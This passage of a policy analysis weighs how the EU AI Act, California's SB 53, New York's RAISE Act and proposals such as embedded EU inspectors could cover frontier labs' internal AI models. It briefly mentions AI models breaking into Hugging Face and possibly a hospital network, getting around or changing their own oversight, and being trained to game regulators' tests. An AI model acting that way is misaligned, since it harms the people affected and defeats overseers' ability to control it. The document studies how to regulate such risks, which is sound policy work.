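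The lack of information is partly circular. A regulator needs to know a model's training compute, capabilities and uses to show that a law covers it, but often cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. When a product is public, users, outside researchers and competitors all provide clues. The problem is smaller for the AI Office because nearly every frontier lab already sells some model in the EU and must answer the Office's questions as its provider. It would be most serious with a lab that sold nothing there.

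Kwon and Casper give three reasons why these gaps persist. First, an agent that speeds up the next training run is doing useful work while its developer is still improving it, so no line between research and use will suit every case. Second, companies have legitimate trade secrets. Third, competition discourages caution. Protecting a valuable in-house model may take an isolated network, hardware that prevents anyone from copying the weights, monitoring for disloyal staff and checks on every supplier. All this costs money and slows the company down, and a rival that takes more risk may gain a lasting lead.

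### New guidelines and a revised Code

Regulatory guidance is one of the routes they list for settling scope, and the Commission could issue it without a vote in Parliament. The present guidelines already treat some essential internal processes as placing a model on the market. A revision could settle four further points:

- whether building a model that the company means to sell is an "essential" process;
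- whether models with systemic risk can ever use the exception for minor internal processes, which the Commission's Q&A of spring 2025 ruled out;
- whether the research exclusion in Article 3(63) covers only a model's own development or also its use to develop other models;
- when trials by staff become ordinary use.

If the Commission answered all four questions in favour of coverage, its guidelines would clearly cover model B, even if staff used it only to build successors. They would cover model C, which only Californian staff use, if the Commission also added the test from its FAQ, which depends on where the customers are. Model D, the small interpretability model, would remain exempt as scientific research. In September, Huxiu, citing Euractiv, reported that labs' internal models might soon come under the EU's safety rules. New guidelines would be the quickest way to bring them under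 those rules.

They would also give developers fair warning, which would weaken the objection that a fine had no foreseeable basis. But a developer could still argue that the Commission had misread the definitions.

The Code of Practice can also be revised without amending the Act. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, defends it as "a mechanism for updating expectations without reopening the law", but accepts that critics reasonably doubt whether a voluntary code can be relied on so heavily. Nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in drafting the first version, so a thorough revision might also be slow.

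*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) proposes that the next revision have the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which its developer has to make a judgement that is not purely technical. Companies would have to place their decisions in the taxonomy and explain the principles behind them, but could still decide as they liked. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the task but declined. OpenAI chose to risk overestimating the model's capability rather than underestimating it. Martino Lena finds this choice defensible, but objects that the published report does not distinguish it from a technical finding.

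The taxonomy would not change which models the Act covers, but it could help with internal deployment if it included the decision that a model has finished testing and is ready for staff to use. That decision is a matter of judgement, and its date may determine when the Act starts to apply.

A more direct change would be for signatories to agree to submit the Model Report when their staff begin to rely on a model, not only when they place it on the market. The AI Office would then receive reports on both B and C, because a voluntary commitment can apply outside the EU. D would need no report, since it poses no systemic risk. However, signatories would gain little from extending the Code to models that the Act may not cover, and they could withdraw from it.

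### A test case before the Court of Justice

The Commission could create a test case by fining a developer over a model that only its staff use. The developer could challenge the fine in the EU's General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice.

This could take a long time. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that would give a provider at least 14 days to respond to preliminary findings and set a five-year limitation period for fines. At the slowest, a breach in 2026 could lead to a fine in 2031 and a final judgment some years later.

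The cases the Commission is considering may not settle the question either. If one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was already on sale in the EU, the Court could decide the case on a provider's duties for marketed models and never discuss internal use. A better test would be a case about a lab whose staff had relied on a model like B for months without an accident, while the AI Office received no report on the model.

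Such a case would be risky for the Commission. If the Court held that in-house use never counts as placing a model on the market, B would be outside the model duties until the legislature changed the law. The Court could also accept the rule on essential processes but reject the special treatment of models with systemic risk. B might then still be outside those duties if the developer used it only to build models that it never meant to sell. Winning on B would do little to help the Commission in a case against C, which nobody in the EU can use, and D would remain exempt.

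### Amending the Act

EU lawmakers reopened the Act this year but concentrated on other subjects. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown*, talks on the Digital Omnibus broke down at one point over whether to leave machinery, medical devices and similar products to sectoral law, as the centre-right in Parliament wanted, with Germany's backing. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). After the summer's break-ins, lawmakers asked about testing, which is a narrower subject than everyday use by staff.

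Kwon and Casper mention revised definitions as an option but do not draft any. At least four kinds of amendment are possible, and they would affect the example models differently.

| Amendment | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add models to "putting into service" in Articles 2(1)(a), 3(3) and 3(11) | Covered | Not covered, as nobody uses it in the Union | Exempt as scientific research |
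| Move Recital 97's rule on integrated models, with its exception, into an article | Covered | Not covered | Exempt as scientific research |
| Apply the systemic-risk duties to any model above 10^25 FLOP whose developer sells another general-purpose model in the EU | Covered | Covered | Below the threshold |
| Apply duties according to what a model does inside the company | Covered | Depends on the link to the Union | Probably not covered |

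Extending the definition of "putting into service" to models looks like the simplest option, but it would require other changes. The drafters would have to remove the definition's reference to an intended purpose in the case of models, and make the research exclusion in Article 3(63) end when a developer puts its model into service. Without an exception for minor uses, a software company that trained a model with 10^24 FLOP and used it only to summarise its own meetings would have to publish a summary of the training content.

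Moving Recital 97's rule into an article would avoid most of these problems, because the recital already contains such an exception. It would also give the stricter treatment of models with systemic risk the legal basis it now lacks. If Pistillo is right that the legislature may have seen no need to mention putting models into service, the amendment would only give legal force to what the drafters already intended. For B, this is the best of the four proposals. Lawmakers could limit the amendment to the duties to notify, assess risks, report incidents and secure the model.

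Neither change would cover model C. A trigger based on training compute could cover it, if the law also specified a link with the Union. That link could be the company's other business in the EU. The developer of B and C sells model A there, so the Act could require it to manage the risks of all its largest models. EU competition law already applies to some conduct abroad that has substantial effects in the Union. But the US government would probably object to EU rules for a model that never leaves California.

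In the Huxiu article, Zhang Ying predicts that the law will develop in roughly this direction, with a new category of "quasi-provider" for companies still training or testing a model. A quasi-provider might have to monitor the model's reasoning, isolate it behind two layers of network protection and report security incidents. Zhang would also have the law presume the developer is at fault if the model causes harm, because outsiders can rarely trace a failure to one engineer's decision.

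Training compute is easy to define, but it doesn't reflect how much a model is used. Kwon and Casper suggest a limit on cumulative inference compute, the total computing power a model uses when it runs. A model needs roughly two operations per active parameter to process one token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 10^11 active parameters could process 5×10^12 tokens before it reached a limit of 10^24 FLOP. If a company had a thousand engineers and each engineer's agents used 100 million tokens a day, it would reach the limit in 50 days.

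This limit would require security measures once a model had run a certain amount, and a company could not avoid it by calling the work research. But it would be a poor measure of danger, because a capable agent might break into a hospital's network with a few million tokens, far fewer than the trillions a harmless model might use to label images.

Their other suggestion is to base duties on the model's function. Duties could begin when a company relies on a model for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix and colleagues, could help lawmakers draft such a test. As Pistillo summarises it, the report describes the permissions that an internal model may need to read, change or run its own hardware, weights, training and oversight mechanisms, or those of its successors. A model's permission to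 change its own oversight is a much better warning sign than the size of its training run. However, a regulator would have to rely on the company to report which permissions it had granted.

Any amendment would also take time. Uuk recounts that the Future of Life Institute and others warned in August 2021 that the draft Act did not address general-purpose AI. The Slovenian presidency of the Council suggested treating it separately that November, and negotiators agreed on the present rules in December 2023. Those rules became enforceable in August 2026, five years after the warning. A short amendment on in-house models could move faster, as the Omnibus did, but the Omnibus negotiators were under pressure from an August deadline for the high-risk rules.

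The Commission cannot shorten this process by acting alone, because it can change the compute threshold but not the definitions in Article 3.

### What US state laws say about internal use

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of [their] frontier models" (as quoted by Apollo Research). This includes the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

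According to Kwon and Casper, this means the developer must review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Every quarter, it must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and incident reports must note whether internal use was involved. Employees who work on these risks can raise concerns anonymously, and the company must give monthly updates on its investigation.

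California's SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and it requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy one. Internal use falls outside that definition and has separate duties, which mostly involve confidential reporting. This approach would be useful for the EU, because the AI Act's difficulties with internal deployment come largely from trying to fit a company's use of its own tool into the term "placing on the market".

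California's SB 53 does not define "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the length of use, how closely the model is integrated with other systems or how much the company relies on it. The state also receives summaries without the underlying test data, and no independent body checks the summaries.

SB 53's compute threshold would be too high for the EU's purposes. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and B and C each took 5×10^25. C's developer would therefore have no duties for it under California's law, even though C's only users are in California. Huxiu notes that later training counts towards the total, so either model could exceed the threshold if its developer kept training it. If the EU borrowed SB 53's wording but kept its own threshold of 10^25 FLOP, both models would exceed it. D would be far below either threshold.

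If the EU adopted a similar text, it would need to define "internal" carefully. According to Pistillo, *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025), by Acharya and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines the term to include models that a company also lets a few outside experts use. If the law covered only models that no one but employees could use, a developer could give one outside consultant access and argue that the rules no longer applied.

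New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions on internal use as California's law, and it also uses the word "extensively" without defining it. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident but lacks California's protections for whistleblowers. It covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

Its most useful addition is registration. A large developer must file a statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before developing or operating a frontier model in New York, and must renew it every two years. The state then knows which companies to question, though not which models they run internally. The EU could go further by extending the Act's early notification rule to every training run above 10^25 FLOP, whether or not the company plans to sell the result. The AI Office would then at least know that B existed,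 and the developer would have little extra work because it has to estimate its compute anyway. Whether the AI Office also learned about C would depend on how far the rule applied to companies outside the EU.

Illinois passed an AI safety law in July 2026. According to Huxiu, developing a model can trigger obligations under the law, which also requires a yearly third-party audit. The main disclosure duties still depend on deploying a new or substantially changed model. A company would therefore not have to publish a report on a model it kept in-house, but an auditor could look at how the company handles the risks of such models.

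### EU experts inside the laboratories

Hungary has proposed a measure that would not depend on the market definitions. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that the country published an informal discussion paper in October, which its science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. The paper proposes a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who could join the work while a company is still developing and testing a model. They would assess its risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the development of models they judged too risky. The team would be for models like B and C, but not D, which is too small to count as frontier AI.

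The AI Act gives the Commission no comparable power to keep staff in a laboratory permanently or stop a training run because its experts are worried. The draft procedural rules that Bertuzzi describes would give it access to source code, weights and the servers that host a model, but only for models that Chapter V covers. Hungary's plan would therefore need either a new law or the companies' consent. Most frontier labs are in the United States, where EU officials cannot enter a building uninvited, though the EU could make access a condition of selling models in Europe.

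Some companies might consent to outside evaluation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". A few days earlier, as Martino Lena points out, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK AI Security Institute access. The minister, Tanács, welcomed similar ideas in a recent essay by Amodei, but said that voluntary commitments were not enough and that governments had to take up the ideas. The UK episode supports Tanács's view, because a company that grants access voluntarily can also withhold it.

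Other industries accept this kind of supervision. Kwon and Casper mention that the US nuclear regulator has on-site inspectors with real-time monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols before testing starts. But the AI Office would need many more people. By July it employed just over 125, including lawyers and economists, and Uuk expected it to grow to about 140. Even five inspectors in each of six laboratories would mean finding 30 experts who could understand a frontier training run, and the laboratories pay such experts very well.

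The EU could also enforce rules for in-house models by restricting a company's public products. Kwon and Casper list several sanctions, including a ban on releasing models externally until the developer can show that it complies internally. Losing the right to sell A in Europe would trouble the developer far more than withdrawing B from the Dublin office. Legislators would still have to give the developer duties for B or C before anyone could punish it for breaching them. Kwon and Casper also suggest personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what their internal systems can do.

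### Objections to regulating internal use

The most common worry is that such rules would burden research. Companies try out many models that they soon abandon, and Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line could discourage useful experiments. A high compute threshold would address much of this worry by excluding D and nearly all academic work, and the exclusion for scientific research could remain. For the largest models, Kwon and Casper argue that a company would only have to take the precautions it already takes for comparable products. Their argument is reasonable for security and risk assessment, but requiring a full report on every snapshot that staff try would be excessive. Quarterly summaries like California's would be more sensible for routine use, with a full report when a company starts to rely on a much more capable model.

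Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. A report on an unreleased model could reveal a new training method, and the report might leak through a security breach or a request under transparency laws. Kwon and Casper note that regulators in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals have ways to check sensitive information without publishing it. But an AI Office archive describing every lab's best unreleased model would be very attractive to foreign intelligence services. It would be safer for officials to inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions.

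Every trigger is hard to measure. Companies can train models to do well on a regulator's tests, and only the company knows how its staff use a model. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by using training compute to decide which models are covered, then setting the strictness of the duties according to each model's permissions and work. A developer that understated its use of a model would then still have to notify the AI Office that the model existed. To catch false statements, the office would need to be able to inspect logs. Employees who report violations would also need protection, since they may be the office's only source of information, apart from the company itself, about a model with no outside users.

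Stricter rules might also persuade companies to move the work. Kwon and Casper expect companies to arrange their activities to keep the advantages of internal AI, whatever the rules. If the Act covered own use only in the Union, a developer could cut off access for its engineers in Dublin, turning B into C. Europe would lose good jobs and the model would be no safer. Rules that applied to all the largest models of any company selling general-purpose AI in the EU would remove this incentive, because the same duties would apply in B and C. The company could then avoid those duties only by giving up its European customers, which few large developers would do just to avoid reporting on an internal tool.

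Some people think the Act is already sufficient. Pistillo argues that the apparent conflict between its provisions is "only superficial" and that, read together, they cover most internal deployment. EU officials have insisted that the current rules are strong enough. If this view is right, an amendment is unnecessary and could do harm, because a developer facing a fine could cite it as evidence that the Act had not previously covered in-house models. Lawmakers could limit this risk by stating in the amendment that it confirms the existing rule.

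Pistillo's reading of the Act draws on seven recitals as well as the articles. Developers should not need a court judgment to find out whether they must notify the Commission before a training run.
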